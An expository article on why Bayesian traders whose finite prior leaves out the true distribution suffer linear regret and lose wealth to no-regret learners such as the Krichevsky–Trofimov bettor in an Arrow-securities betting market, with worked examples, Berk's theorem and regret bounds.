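# Why Bayesian learners with a wrong prior suffer linear regret and lose their wealth to no-regret learners

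## What do Bayesian and no-regret learners do in a betting market?

Bayesian learning is the standard account, in economics and statistics, of how to learn from data. A Bayesian learner assigns a probability to each candidate description of the world and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule as evidence comes in. No-regret learning comes from game theory and computer science. A no-regret learner needs no theory of where the data come from. It adjusts its choices so that in the long run it does almost as well as if it had repeated the best single choice throughout. One way to compare the two is to have learners of both kinds bet their own money against each other in a market, round after round, and see who ends up with the money.

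A Bayesian whose finite list of candidate probabilities includes the true ones does about as well as a trader who knew them from the start, and it drives out slower learners. *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) showed that markets with a full set of securities favour such Bayesians, all else equal, but that this can fail when some securities are missing. If every candidate is wrong, even slightly, the Bayesian becomes certain of the one closest to the truth. From then on it falls behind the best fixed bet by a constant average amount of log-wealth per round, and any no-regret competitor ends up with all the wealth in the limit.

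### The market

In each round, exactly one of $S$ possible states occurs. State $s$ has probability $q_s$, regardless of what happened in earlier rounds, and $q = (q_1, \dots, q_S)$ is the true distribution. Before the state is known, traders buy Arrow securities. The Arrow security for state $s$ pays one unit of wealth if $s$ occurs and nothing otherwise.

Ordinary assets pay in several states, but traders can usually build Arrow securities out of them. Suppose there are two states, a bond that pays one unit in both, and a share that pays one unit only in state 2. Holding one bond and selling one share short pays one unit in state 1 and nothing in state 2, the same as the Arrow security for state 1. This works whenever there are as many linearly independent assets as states and traders can sell short.

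Every trader puts down its whole wealth each round. Write $w^n$ for trader $n$'s share of total wealth and $\alpha^n_s$ for the fraction of it that the trader spends on security $s$. With one unit of each security for sale, the price has to equal the money that traders spend on it:

$$p_s = \sum_n w^n \alpha^n_s$$

The price of each security is the average of the traders' bets on it, weighted by their wealth, and the prices of all the securities add up to one. Trader $n$ receives $\alpha^n_s w^n / p_s$ units of security $s$, so if state $s$ occurs, the trader's wealth is multiplied by $\alpha^n_s / p_s$.

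Two traders start with equal wealth. The first bets 80% of its money on state 1 and 20% on state 2, and the second bets 70% and 30%. The securities cost 0.75 and 0.25. If state 1 occurs, the first trader multiplies its wealth by 0.8/0.75, and its share of the total rises to 53.3%. If state 2 occurs, it multiplies its wealth by 0.2/0.25, and its share falls to 40%. One trader gains what the other loses. Because the price cancels out, the ratio of the first trader's wealth to the second's is multiplied by the ratio of their bets on the state that occurred, which is 8/7 for state 1 and 2/3 for state 2.

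A trader that bets nothing on a state loses everything if that state occurs, because its wealth is multiplied by zero, and it then has nothing left to bet. A sensible learner therefore bets at least a little on every possible state, however unlikely it thinks the state is.

### Why log-wealth, and why bet one's beliefs

A gambler who maximises expected wealth in such a market is likely to end up with nothing over many bets. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, imagined a gambler with a private wire that reports the results of ball games while bets are still open, but sometimes reports them wrongly. Suppose the wire is right 70% of the time and bets are at even money. Staking everything on every bet maximises his expected capital, which grows by a factor of 1.4 per bet. But his chance of having any money after twenty bets is $0.7^{20}$, less than one in a thousand.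 His expected capital is high only because he becomes very rich in the rare case that he wins every bet. If he stakes 40% of his capital each time, it grows by about 8.6% per bet in the long run, and no other fixed fraction does better.

The 40% comes from maximising the expected logarithm of wealth. Wealth multiplies over repeated bets, so its logarithm adds up, and by the law of large numbers the average gain in log-wealth per round approaches its expected value. Kelly was explicit that the argument depends on the gambler reinvesting his winnings, not on how much he enjoys money. If the gambler's wife let him bet one dollar a week but not his winnings, he should put the whole dollar on the bet with the highest expected payoff. Kelly proved his result only against gamblers who also bet in fixed proportions. Thorp (1975), in *Portfolio Choice and the Kelly Criterion*, credits Leo Breiman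 with a much more general version in 1960 and 1961, and traces the idea of logarithmic utility to Daniel Bernoulli, around 1730.

Now suppose a trader believes that state $s$ has probability $b_s$. Its expected gain in log-wealth over the round is

$$\sum_s b_s \ln \frac{\alpha_s}{p_s} = \sum_s b_s \ln \alpha_s - \sum_s b_s \ln p_s$$

A trader who takes prices as given can influence only the first sum, which is largest at $\alpha = b$. The trader should therefore bet its beliefs, dividing its wealth among the securities in proportion to the probabilities it assigns, whatever the prices are.

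A trader who gives state 1 a probability of 0.7 spends most of its money on that state's security even at a price of 0.75, but much of this spending cancels out. A trader who divides its wealth exactly in proportion to prices gets it all back in every state, so that division is equivalent to holding cash. At prices of 0.75 and 0.25, betting 0.7 and 0.3 of its wealth is therefore the same as keeping 93.3% in cash and staking 6.7% on state 2, which the trader considers underpriced. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, derive the same prices and the same changes in wealth from stakes written this second way.

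If the trader bets some other $\alpha$, it gives up $\sum_s b_s \ln(b_s/\alpha_s)$ in expected log-wealth, which is positive unless $\alpha = b$. Put the truth in place of the belief and the quantity becomes the relative entropy, also known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, of a distribution $\theta$ from the truth:

$$I_q(\theta) = \sum_s q_s \ln \frac{q_s}{\theta_s}$$

In the market, a trader who bets $\theta$ every round loses this much log-wealth per round, on average, to a trader who bets the truth.

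### The Bayesian

A Bayesian trader has a set of models, each of them one candidate distribution over the states. Before any data arrive it gives every model a positive probability, and these probabilities are its prior. After each round it applies Bayes' rule: it multiplies the probability of each model by the probability that the model gave to the state that occurred, then rescales so that the results sum to one. With $\lambda^k$ for the current probability of model $\theta^k$, and $s$ for the state that occurred,

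$$\lambda^k_{\text{new}} = \frac{\lambda^k \, \theta^k_s}{\sum_l \lambda^l \, \theta^l_s}$$

The revised probabilities are the posterior. The Bayesian's belief about the next round is its predictive distribution, the average of its models weighted by their posterior probabilities. A Bayesian who wants its log-wealth to grow divides its wealth across the outcomes in proportion to this distribution. If a trader also consumes part of its wealth, has utility equal to the logarithm of its consumption, and discounts the future at a constant rate, its best choice is to consume a fixed fraction of its wealth each round and bet the rest in the same proportions.

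Bayes' rule has the same form as the rule for wealth in the market, with models in place of traders, posterior probabilities in place of wealth shares, and the predictive probability in the denominator in place of the price. Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated a market of 100 traders with equal starting wealth, each with a fixed belief about the event's probability. After 15 rounds, in 10 of which the event occurred, wealth was concentrated around the traders who gave the event a two-thirds chance. The distribution of wealth matched the posterior of a Bayesian who initially considered all probabilities equally likely, even though no individual trader had learned anything. One can likewise picture a single Bayesian as a fund that gives each of its models some starting capital to bet.

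A prior is well-specified if one of its models is the truth, and misspecified otherwise. Consider a market with two states in which state 1 occurs with probability 0.7, and a Bayesian whose three models give state 1 probabilities of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.3. None of the models gives 0.7, so the prior is misspecified, though not severely. The relative entropies of the models from the truth are 0.028, 0.154 and 0.339, respectively, so the 0.8 model is the closest. The Bayesian can still bet 0.7, because a suitable mixture of its models averages to that.

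### The no-regret learner

Regret compares a trader with the best fixed bet in hindsight: the one division of wealth that, repeated in every round, would have made the most money on the states that actually occurred. The comparison starts from equal wealth. If the trader bet $\alpha_{t,s}$ on state $s$ in round $t$, and $s_t$ is the state that occurred, its regret after $T$ rounds is

$$R_T = \max_{\alpha} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln \alpha_{s_t} - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln \alpha_{t,s_t}$$

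The best fixed bet in hindsight is the observed frequencies of the states, for the same reason that a trader should bet its beliefs. Nobody can know these frequencies in advance. Even a trader who knew the true probabilities would have some regret, because the frequencies in a finite sample usually differ from them. With two states, the expected regret is about half a unit of log-wealth, however long the market runs.

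A "fixed" bet here means keeping fixed proportions of wealth in each asset, which requires constant trading. Orabona (2019), in *Online Learning*, gives the example of two stocks, one whose price never moves and one whose price halves and doubles on alternate days. Buying and holding either stock gains nothing over each two-day cycle, while rebalancing every morning to split wealth equally between them earns 12.5%.

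A no-regret learner is one whose regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so its regret per round goes to zero. The guarantee usually covers every sequence of states, including one that an adversary picks to do the most harm. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, calls the property a kind of lower bound on rationality, since a trader who always responds optimally also has it. Even simple algorithms have this property.

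Betting the frequencies observed so far is the most obvious candidate for a no-regret rule, but it isn't one. If state 1 occurs in the first round, the trader then bets everything on state 1 and loses it all the first time state 2 occurs. Hartline describes a milder form of this failure in games where payoffs add up instead of multiplying and the learner has to pick a single action each round. In these games, following whichever action has done best so far can earn nothing on a sequence where either action, played throughout, would have paid off half the time. An adversary can construct such a sequence against any deterministic rule, so learners have to randomise. A trader in the market can divide its wealth between the states instead.

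What it does need is a stake on states that have not yet come up. The Krichevsky–Trofimov rule supplies one by adding half a count to each state. If state $s$ has occurred $n_s$ times in $n$ rounds, the next bet on it is

$$\frac{n_s + \tfrac12}{n + S/2}$$

With two states, the rule splits its first bet equally between them. If state 1 then occurs, the next bet puts 0.75 on state 1 and 0.25 on state 2. Orabona states the rule for bets on a coin and proves that its regret after $T$ rounds is at most $\tfrac12 \ln T + 1$ on any sequence of heads and tails. After a million rounds, the total regret is less than 8 units of log-wealth.

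Some no-regret learners choose from a fixed list of bets. Each round, the upper confidence bound (UCB) rule favors bets with a good record or few trials. Suppose a UCB learner can bet 0.7, 0.9 or 0.3 on state 1, and it plays against the Bayesian with models 0.8, 0.9 and 0.3. The lists differ only in that the UCB learner's has the true probability, 0.7, where the Bayesian's has 0.8, so a contest between them tests the lists as much as the methods. The Krichevsky–Trofimov rule doesn't use a list, so it gives a cleaner comparison with the Bayesian.

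### Three rounds by hand

Suppose the Bayesian starts with probability one third on each model and plays against a Krichevsky–Trofimov bettor of equal wealth, and the states come up 1, 2, 1.

| Round | Bayesian's weights on 0.8, 0.9, 0.3 | Bayesian's bet on state 1 | Krichevsky–Trofimov bet on state 1 | Price of security 1 | State | Bayesian's wealth share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
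| 1 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.500 | 0.583 | 1 | 0.571 |
| 2 | 0.400, 0.450, 0.150 | 0.770 | 0.750 | 0.761 | 2 | 0.551 |
| 3 | 0.348, 0.196, 0.457 | 0.591 | 0.500 | 0.550 | 1 | 0.592 |
| 4 | 0.471, 0.298, 0.232 | 0.714 | 0.625 | 0.678 | | |

The Bayesian's opening bet on state 1 is the average of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.3. When state 1 occurs, the Bayesian multiplies the three equal weights by these numbers and rescales them to 0.40, 0.45 and 0.15. State 2 occurs next. The model 0.9 gave it a probability of only 0.1, so that model loses much of its weight, and 0.3, the worst of the three models, leads for one round. State 1 then occurs again and puts 0.8 in front.

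After three rounds the Bayesian holds 59% of the wealth. Its regret is 0.49, while its opponent's is higher, at 0.86, because the opponent began with no opinion. The Bayesian is about to bet 0.714 on state 1, which is closer to the truth than any of its models. If it bet 0.714 forever, it would lose only about 0.0005 of log-wealth per round to a trader who knew the truth, roughly a sixtieth of what it would lose by betting 0.8. But the mixture happens to be this good only because all three models still carry weight in the early rounds. As more data arrive, nearly all of that weight moves to the model 0.8, and the bet moves toward 0.8 with it.

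## Where do a Bayesian's beliefs go when the truth is outside its prior?

The Bayesian with the models 0.8, 0.9 and 0.3 ends up certain of 0.8, even though state 1 has probability 0.7 and at least one of its early bets was closer to 0.7 than 0.8 is. With any finite list of wrong models, the Bayesian ends up certain of the one closest to the truth in relative entropy, as long as there is no tie for closest. The proof uses only Bayes' rule and the law of large numbers.

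### Why the closest model takes all the weight

Compare two models on the list, $\theta^k$ and $\theta^l$. In each round, Bayes' rule rescales their probabilities by the same number, which cancels out of their ratio. So after $t$ rounds

$$\ln \frac{\lambda^k_t}{\lambda^l_t} = \ln \frac{\lambda^k_0}{\lambda^l_0} + \sum_{\tau=1}^{t} \ln \frac{\theta^k_{s_\tau}}{\theta^l_{s_\tau}}$$

The left-hand side is the log-odds of the two models. Every round adds one term to it, and that term depends only on which state occurred. Because the states are independent draws from the truth $q$, the terms are independent too, and they all have the same mean:

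$$\sum_s q_s \ln \frac{\theta^k_s}{\theta^l_s} = \sum_s q_s \ln \frac{q_s}{\theta^l_s} - \sum_s q_s \ln \frac{q_s}{\theta^k_s} = I_q(\theta^l) - I_q(\theta^k)$$

By the law of large numbers, the log-odds divided by $t$ converge to this difference with probability one. If $\theta^k$ is the closer model, the difference is positive, so the log-odds grow in proportion to time and the odds grow exponentially. *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos, 2025), which studies Bayesian and no-regret traders competing in the betting market, uses this argument to show that the posterior probability of a unique closest model converges to one. The argument does not require the truth to be on the list. If the truth is on the list, its relative entropy is zero, so it is the closest model and the same result applies.

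In the running example, the log-odds of 0.8 over 0.9 fall by 0.118 when state 1 occurs and rise by 0.693 when state 2 occurs. State 1 occurs 70% of the time, so these log-odds rise by 0.1255 per round on average, which is the difference between the relative entropies, 0.1537 and 0.0282. The log-odds of 0.8 over 0.3 rise faster, by about 0.311 per round. The table shows what happens if the Bayesian starts with equal weights and the states occur in exactly their true proportions.

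| Rounds | Weight on 0.8 | Weight on 0.9 | Weight on 0.3 | Bet on state 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.667 |
| 10 | 0.752 | 0.214 | 0.034 | 0.805 |
| 20 | 0.923 | 0.075 | 0.002 | 0.807 |
| 50 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.000 | 0.800 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.800 |

By round 100 the odds favour 0.8 over 0.9 by about 280,000 to 1, and over 0.3 by about 30 trillion to 1. Real samples stray from the true proportions, but from equal starting weights 0.8 still leads whenever the observed frequency of state 1 is between 56.1% and 85.5%.

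The prior only adds a constant to the log-odds, so it can delay the result but not change it. If the Bayesian initially considered 0.9 a thousand times as likely as 0.8, the two models would become equally likely after about 55 rounds.

Berk proved the general theorem in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (1966). He showed that under certain conditions, the posterior ends up inside a set he called the asymptotic carrier, even when there are infinitely many models. For a finite list of models, this set consists of those closest to the truth, and there may be more than one. *Convergence rate of Markov chain methods for genomic motif discovery* (2013) quotes a step from Berk's proof showing that the posterior probability of everything outside a neighbourhood of the closest models falls exponentially with the number of observations. In *Consistency a Posteriori*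 (1970), Berk gave conditions under which the posterior settles on a single point, again without assuming that any model is true.

### Why the Bayesian gives up a mixture that is exactly right

With a weight of 0.8 on the model 0.8 and 0.2 on the model 0.3, the Bayesian would bet the true probability, $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.7$, on state 1. To keep that mixture, it would have to hold the odds of 0.8 over 0.3 at four to one, a log-odds of 1.39. But the log-odds rise by an average of 0.311 per round, so if they start at zero, their average passes 1.39 between the fourth and fifth rounds and keeps rising.

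The Bayesian drops the mixture because its prior assumes that a single one of the three models generates the states in every round. Under that assumption, a mixture only reflects uncertainty about which model is right, and data remove that uncertainty. To justify keeping the mixture, the Bayesian would need a different hypothesis, in which a random device picks the model 0.8 with probability 80% or the model 0.3 with probability 20% in each round, and the chosen model then generates the state. This hypothesis is equivalent to the truth. After 100 rounds with states in their true proportions, it gives the observed sequence about 17 times the probability that the model 0.8 does, and after 1,000 rounds more than a trillion times. But it isn't one of the three models, so its prior probability is zero, and it stays at zero because Bayes' rule updates probabilities by multiplying them.

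A Bayesian is like a fund with capital in each model. To keep a fixed mixture, the fund would have to move money from the 0.8 model back to the 0.3 model after most rounds, like an investor rebalancing two stocks daily, but Bayes' rule doesn't include this rebalancing.

Bayesian updating also has no step that checks whether the best model on the list is any good. Liang's (2022) lecture notes, *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, illustrate this with an agent who considers only two models, which are mirror images of each other. Suppose the models give state 1 probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and state 1 occurs every time. After 20 rounds, the odds in favour of the 0.8 model are about a trillion to one. The agent is now practically certain that state 2 will occur in a fifth of future rounds, although it has never seen state 2. As the run continues, it becomes less likely under both models,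 yet the agent grows more certain of the 0.8 model.

### What "closest" means

Relative entropy and plain distance can rank two models differently by how close they are to the truth. Suppose state 1 has probability 0.1 and the Bayesian has two models, which assign it probabilities 0.25 and 0.01. The 0.01 model is off by 0.09 and the 0.25 model by 0.15. But the relative entropy is 0.144 for the 0.01 model and 0.072 for the 0.25 model, so the Bayesian becomes certain of the 0.25 model.

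The model 0.01 does slightly better than the model 0.25 in most rounds and much worse in a few. The odds of 0.25 over 0.01 shrink by about a quarter each time state 2 occurs and grow 25-fold each time state 1 occurs. In ten typical rounds, state 1 occurs once and the odds roughly double. In the extreme case, a model gives some state a probability of zero. That model is infinitely far from any truth under which the state can occur, and the state's first occurrence eliminates the model permanently.

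This is the right way for a trader to rank models, because relative entropy also measures what a fixed bet costs. So the Bayesian at least settles on the model in its prior that gives the best fixed bet.

### Ties

If two models are equally close to the truth, the posterior doesn't settle on either. Suppose state 1 has probability 0.5 and the Bayesian starts with equal weights on the models 0.4 and 0.6. Each time state 1 occurs, the log-odds of 0.6 over 0.4 rise by 0.405, and each time state 2 occurs, they fall by the same amount. The log-odds therefore follow a random walk that is as likely to go up as down.

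Even with balanced evidence, a Bayesian rarely stays undecided, because a random walk's typical distance from its starting point grows with the square root of time. When state 1 has occurred 12 more times than state 2, the Bayesian is 99% sure of 0.6. The chance that one state leads by at least 12 is about 73% after 1,000 rounds and about 99% after a million. With probability one, the walk also returns to zero infinitely often and crosses every level on either side. The Bayesian therefore becomes nearly certain of one wrong model, then of the other, and keeps alternating forever.

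Whenever the two states have occurred equally often, the Bayesian bets exactly 0.5, which is the true probability. This happens about 80 times in the first 10,000 rounds and about 800 times in the first million, a shrinking share of all rounds. The asymptotic carrier in Berk's theorem has two members here. Berk's paper also gives an example where the posterior never converges to any distribution over the carrier.

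*Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) discusses the same situation with the models 0.2 and 0.8. At any sample size $n$, there is at least a 32% chance that one model's posterior probability is roughly $2^{-\sqrt{n}/2}$ or smaller, which is about one in a thousand after 400 observations. Biologists know a version of this problem as the fair balance paradox. Yang conjectured in 2007 that it explains why Bayesian methods are often overconfident about evolutionary trees.

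Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, consider exact ties somewhat artificial. Their example is a statistician who fits normal distributions with means of at least 1 or at most −1 to data whose true mean is 0. Near-ties are harder to dismiss because the Bayesian can behave for a very long time as if the tie were exact.

### How long it takes

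"Exponentially fast" describes what happens eventually, and the exponent can be tiny. Liang works through an example in which the truth is 2/3 and the models are 0.8 and 0.5. Their relative entropies are 0.049 and 0.057 in natural logarithms, so 0.8 eventually wins, but its log-odds rise by only 0.008 per round on average, far less than a single round typically moves them up or down. After 1,000 rounds, the 0.5 model still has about a 35% chance of being ahead, and it takes about 37,000 rounds for that chance to fall to 1%.

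Grünwald and van Ommen point out that concentration can be much slower when the prior is misspecified than when it contains the truth. With the earlier models 0.2 and 0.8, if the truth is 0.8, the chance that 0.2 fits the data at least as well as 0.8 after 50 rounds is about two in a million. (They print a figure ten times as high, but the binomial probabilities add up to this one.) If the truth is 0.6, the model 0.8 is still the closest, but the chance is about one in ten. The chance shrinks by about 20% per round when the truth is 0.8 and by only about 2% per round when the truth is 0.6, so the Bayesian needs roughly eleven times as many observations in the second case to make the chance of favoring the worse model equally small.

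A prior that includes the truth also has a safeguard that a misspecified prior may lack. The odds of a wrong model $\theta$ against the truth are multiplied each round by $\theta_s/q_s$, whose expected value is $\sum_s q_s (\theta_s/q_s) = 1$. So the expected odds never grow, and the chance that the odds ever reach a hundred times their starting value is at most one in a hundred.

When the truth is not on the list, the expected odds can grow. In the running example, the odds of 0.3 against 0.8 are multiplied by 0.375 when state 1 occurs and by 3.5 when state 2 occurs, so the expected factor is 1.3125. The expected odds in favour of the worst model on the list grow by 31% per round, even though the odds go to zero with probability one. Like the average capital of Kelly's gambler who stakes everything on every bet, this average is high only because of rare sequences, in this case those where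 state 2 occurs unusually often. Kleijn and van der Vaart prove that the expected factor cannot exceed one if the set of models is convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members. The Bayesian's list is not convex, because it leaves out 0.7, which is a mixture of 0.3 and 0.8.

### Infinitely many models

Many priors spread their probability over a continuum, so each individual model has probability zero. Kleijn and van der Vaart show that the posterior still concentrates around the closest model if two conditions hold. First, the prior must give enough probability to models that are nearly as close. Second, the set of models must not be too rich. This means that a limited number of convex groups must cover the models at any given distance from the closest one, and each group must be distinguishable from the closest model using the data.

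If the models have a finite number of parameters, the posterior typically ends up within a distance of order $1/\sqrt{n}$ of the closest model after $n$ observations. This is much slower than the exponential rate for a finite list, because a continuum has models right next to the closest one. Relative entropy usually rises with the square of the distance from the closest model, so the evidence against a model at distance $d$ is of order $nd^2$, which is small until $d$ is well above $1/\sqrt{n}$.

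Misspecification is sometimes harmless. Kleijn and van der Vaart find that a Bayesian who fits a curve to data and wrongly assumes normally distributed errors can still learn the right curve.

The condition on richness matters because the posterior can fail to gather near the closest model even when the prior puts probability there. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) gives examples of this, along with simpler proofs of some of the results above. The failure can happen because bad models can predict well as a group. The probability that a group gives to the whole sequence is the product of its predictions in each round, and each prediction is a mixture of its members' predictions. If every such mixture is further from the truth than the closest model by at least some fixed margin, the group loses all its weight.

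The models 0.9 and 0.3 don't meet this condition, because a two-to-one mixture of them gives 0.7. The pair still loses to 0.8, because nearly all the weight within it soon shifts to 0.9. An infinite group can avoid this shift, because it may always contain other models that happen to fit the data so far.

Grünwald and van Ommen produced such a failure in ordinary regression. In their simplest example, half of the data points have an $x$ between −1 and 1 and a $y$ that is pure noise around zero, while the other half lie exactly at the origin. The candidates are polynomials of degree up to 50, under the false assumption that the noise is the same everywhere. The closest model is a flat line, but with 100 data points the Bayesian's fitted curve bends to follow the noise. Their main experiments use up to 50 input variables instead of powers of $x$. There, the Bayesian's average squared error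 was about three times that of the closest model until the sample reached about 100 points. The Bayesian then recovered slowly, and took much longer with 100 variables. For a classification problem with infinitely many parameters, Grünwald and Langford proved in 2007 that the posterior can stay on bad models forever, though the bad model with the most weight keeps changing.

These failures would not hurt a trader, because a trader's log-wealth depends on the probability that the prediction gave the data. The Bayesian in the regression experiments did badly on squared error, but its mixture of many bad curves gave the data a higher probability than the closest model did. Grünwald and van Ommen recommend standard Bayesian updating to anyone who cares only about this probability.

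These failures can't occur in the betting market of Easley and colleagues, because it has finitely many states and every model gives each state at least some minimum probability. A model's average log-probability then depends only on how often each state has occurred. As these frequencies converge, the average log-probabilities converge uniformly across the models, however many there are.

### When actions change the data

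Berk's theorem assumes that the data come from a fixed distribution. The betting market satisfies this assumption because no bet affects which state occurs. But a monopolist's prices affect the demand it observes. If it assumes that the demand curve is a straight line when it is curved, the closest line depends on the prices it has charged, and it chose those prices based on the line it believed in at the time. Esponda and Pouzo proposed the Berk–Nash equilibrium for such cases in 2016. In this equilibrium, the agent's action is best given its beliefs, and its beliefs include only the models that are closest to the truth given the data that this action produces.

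Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, show that a version of Berk's result still holds. The posterior concentrates on models that are nearly closest to the truth, given how often the agent has taken each action so far. If these frequencies converge, they converge to an equilibrium, defined somewhat more generally than Berk–Nash. But they may not converge, and then the closest model can keep changing and the beliefs may never settle.

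Feedback of this kind can mislead even a Bayesian whose prior contains the truth. Suppose demand is one minus the price, plus noise, and production costs nothing, so the best price is 1/2. A seller who believes that demand is 4/3 minus twice the price will charge 1/3. It expects to sell 2/3 of a unit on average at that price, and it does, so its sales don't reveal the mistake, although charging 1/2 would raise its profit by 12.5%. Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto (2026), in *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part II*, prove that such a mistake can persist even if the seller experiments optimally with other prices. Under their regularity conditions, a seller that discounts the future, however slightly, and starts out confident enough in beliefs near such a wrong equilibrium stays near it with probability arbitrarily close to one.

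## Why does the regret grow in proportion to time?

Once a Bayesian is certain of a wrong model, it bets that model in every round and loses the same amount of log-wealth on average each time. Easley and colleagues prove that if a finite prior leaves out the truth, the Bayesian's regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Their proof uses the fact that the Bayesian's bets converge. A second proof adds up what each of the Bayesian's models would have earned. It works even if the bets never converge, and it gives the exact regret on any sequence of states, random or not.

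### The proof from converging bets

Let $\theta^*$ be the closest model in the prior, and compare the Bayesian with a trader who knows the truth and bets $q$ in every round. If state $s$ occurs in round $t$, the Bayesian, who bet $\alpha_{t,s}$ on it, falls behind by

$$\ln \frac{q_s}{\alpha_{t,s}} = \ln \frac{q_s}{\theta^*_s} + \ln \frac{\theta^*_s}{\alpha_{t,s}}$$

The term $\ln(q_s/\theta^*_s)$ depends only on the state, so by the law of large numbers its average over the rounds tends to its expected value, $I_q(\theta^*)$. The term $\ln(\theta^*_s/\alpha_{t,s})$ goes to zero because the bets converge to $\theta^*$, so its average does too. The Bayesian's average regret per round therefore tends to $I_q(\theta^*)$ with probability one.

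The best fixed bet in hindsight does at least as well as $q$ on the states that occurred, so the regret is at least the shortfall against $q$. The difference between the two is the regret of the trader who bets $q$, which is small.

### What a fixed bet costs

Write $\hat q_s$ for the observed frequency of state $s$ after $T$ rounds. The best fixed bet in hindsight is $\hat q$, so the regret of any fixed bet $\theta$ is

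$$\sum_s T \hat q_s \ln \hat q_s - \sum_s T \hat q_s \ln \theta_s = T \, I_{\hat q}(\theta)$$

This is $T$ times the relative entropy of the bet from the observed frequencies. For a trader who bets the truth, it is $T \, I_{\hat q}(q)$. When $\hat q$ is close to $q$, the relative entropy is approximately

$$I_{\hat q}(q) \approx \frac12 \sum_s \frac{(\hat q_s - q_s)^2}{q_s}$$

The expected value of $(\hat q_s - q_s)^2$ is $q_s(1-q_s)/T$. Substituting this and multiplying by $T$ gives an expected regret of about $\tfrac12 \sum_s (1 - q_s) = (S-1)/2$. The number of rounds cancels because the frequencies approach the true probabilities just fast enough to offset the growing number of bets. Easley and colleagues reach the same constant using a result from information theory. It is the lowest long-run expected regret that a trader who knows the true probabilities but not the future can guarantee.

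Any other fixed bet $\alpha$ also loses $I_q(\alpha)$ per round to the trader who bets the truth, so its expected regret is

$$\mathbb{E}[R_T] = T \, I_q(\alpha) + R, \qquad R \approx \frac{S-1}{2}$$

In the running example, state 1 has probability 0.7 and the Bayesian ends up betting 0.8. A fixed bet of 0.8 loses an average of 0.0282 units of log-wealth per round relative to a bet of 0.7. After 1,000 rounds it is 28.2 units behind on average, and its expected regret is about 28.7. If the two traders start with equal wealth and the states occur in their true proportions, the one who bets 0.7 ends up with about 1.7 trillion times as much as the other. The 0.8 bettor's relative wealth halves about every 25 rounds.

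Luck can change these numbers a great deal. The gap of 28.2 has a standard deviation of about 8, and a difference of 8 in log-wealth is a factor of about 3,000 in wealth. But the 0.8 bettor would be ahead after 1,000 rounds only if state 1 occurred at least 753 times, which has a probability of about 0.01%.

### The proof from the models' wealth

The picture of a Bayesian as a fund, with the prior as its models' starting capital, is exact. By Bayes' rule, the Bayesian's bet on the state that occurred, times the new weight of model $k$, equals the old weight times $\theta^k_s$. Multiplying these equations over all the rounds, and then adding them up over the models, gives

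$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_{t,s_t} = \sum_k \lambda^k_0 \prod_{t=1}^{T} \theta^k_{s_t}$$

Dividing both sides by the product of the prices converts bets into wealth. The Bayesian's final wealth is the average of what its models would have earned from the same starting wealth, weighted by their prior rather than posterior probabilities.

After $T$ rounds, a trader who always bet model $\theta^k$ would have $e^{-T I_{\hat q}(\theta^k)}$ times the wealth of the best fixed bet. The Bayesian's regret is therefore exactly

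$$R_T = -\ln \sum_k \lambda^k_0 \, e^{-T I_{\hat q}(\theta^k)}$$

An average is never larger than its largest member, and never smaller than any one member times that member's weight. Let $\hat\theta$ be the model closest to the observed frequencies, and $\hat\lambda_0$ its prior probability. Then

$$T \, I_{\hat q}(\hat\theta) \;\le\; R_T \;\le\; T \, I_{\hat q}(\hat\theta) + \ln \frac{1}{\hat\lambda_0}$$

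As $T$ grows, the observed frequencies converge to the truth, so the regret per round converges to the smallest relative entropy between the truth and any model on the list. If the list is finite and every model on it is wrong, this limit is positive, so the regret grows linearly in $T$.

In the three rounds worked by hand earlier, state 1 occurred twice, and the Bayesian's regret was 0.49, between the bounds of 0.15 and 1.24. After 1,000 rounds in which state 1 occurs 700 times, the bounds are 28.2 and 29.3, and the regret is almost exactly the upper bound. By then the Bayesian has lost nearly all the capital it gave to the models 0.9 and 0.3. It is left with only the third it gave to 0.8, which adds $\ln 3$, or about 1.1, to its regret. A trader who bet the true probabilities would have about five trillion times as much wealth.

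The lower bound also means that the Bayesian can never end up richer than its best model in hindsight would have been, even though some of its early bets, such as 0.714, are better than those of any single model.

The table gives the same Bayesian's regret after 1,000 rounds for various frequencies of state 1. The Bayesian starts with equal weights on 0.8, 0.9 and 0.3.

| Frequency of state 1 | Closest model | Regret after 1,000 rounds |
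|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| 0.50 | 0.3 | 88.3 |
| 0.70 | 0.8 | 29.3 |
| 0.80 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| 0.85 | 0.8 | 9.5 |
| 0.90 | 0.9 | 1.1 |

These numbers don't depend on the order of the states or on the process that produced the states. An adversary trying to maximize this Bayesian's regret would produce state 2 in every round, adding about 0.36 to its regret each time. If the adversary instead produced state 1 in exactly 80% of the rounds, in any order, the Bayesian's total regret would be only 1.1.

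If the prior included the model 0.7 instead of 0.8, it would contain the truth. The expected regret after 1,000 rounds would then be about 1.6. Betting the truth accounts for 0.5 of this, and having given the truth only a third of the capital accounts for the other 1.1.

### Ties

When two models are equally close to the truth, the Bayesian's beliefs never settle, so the proof from converging bets does not apply, but the proof from the models' wealth still does. Suppose again that state 1 has probability 0.5 and the two models give it probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6. Each model has a relative entropy of 0.0204 from the truth, so the regret per round tends to 0.0204, however often the Bayesian's beliefs shift between the two models.

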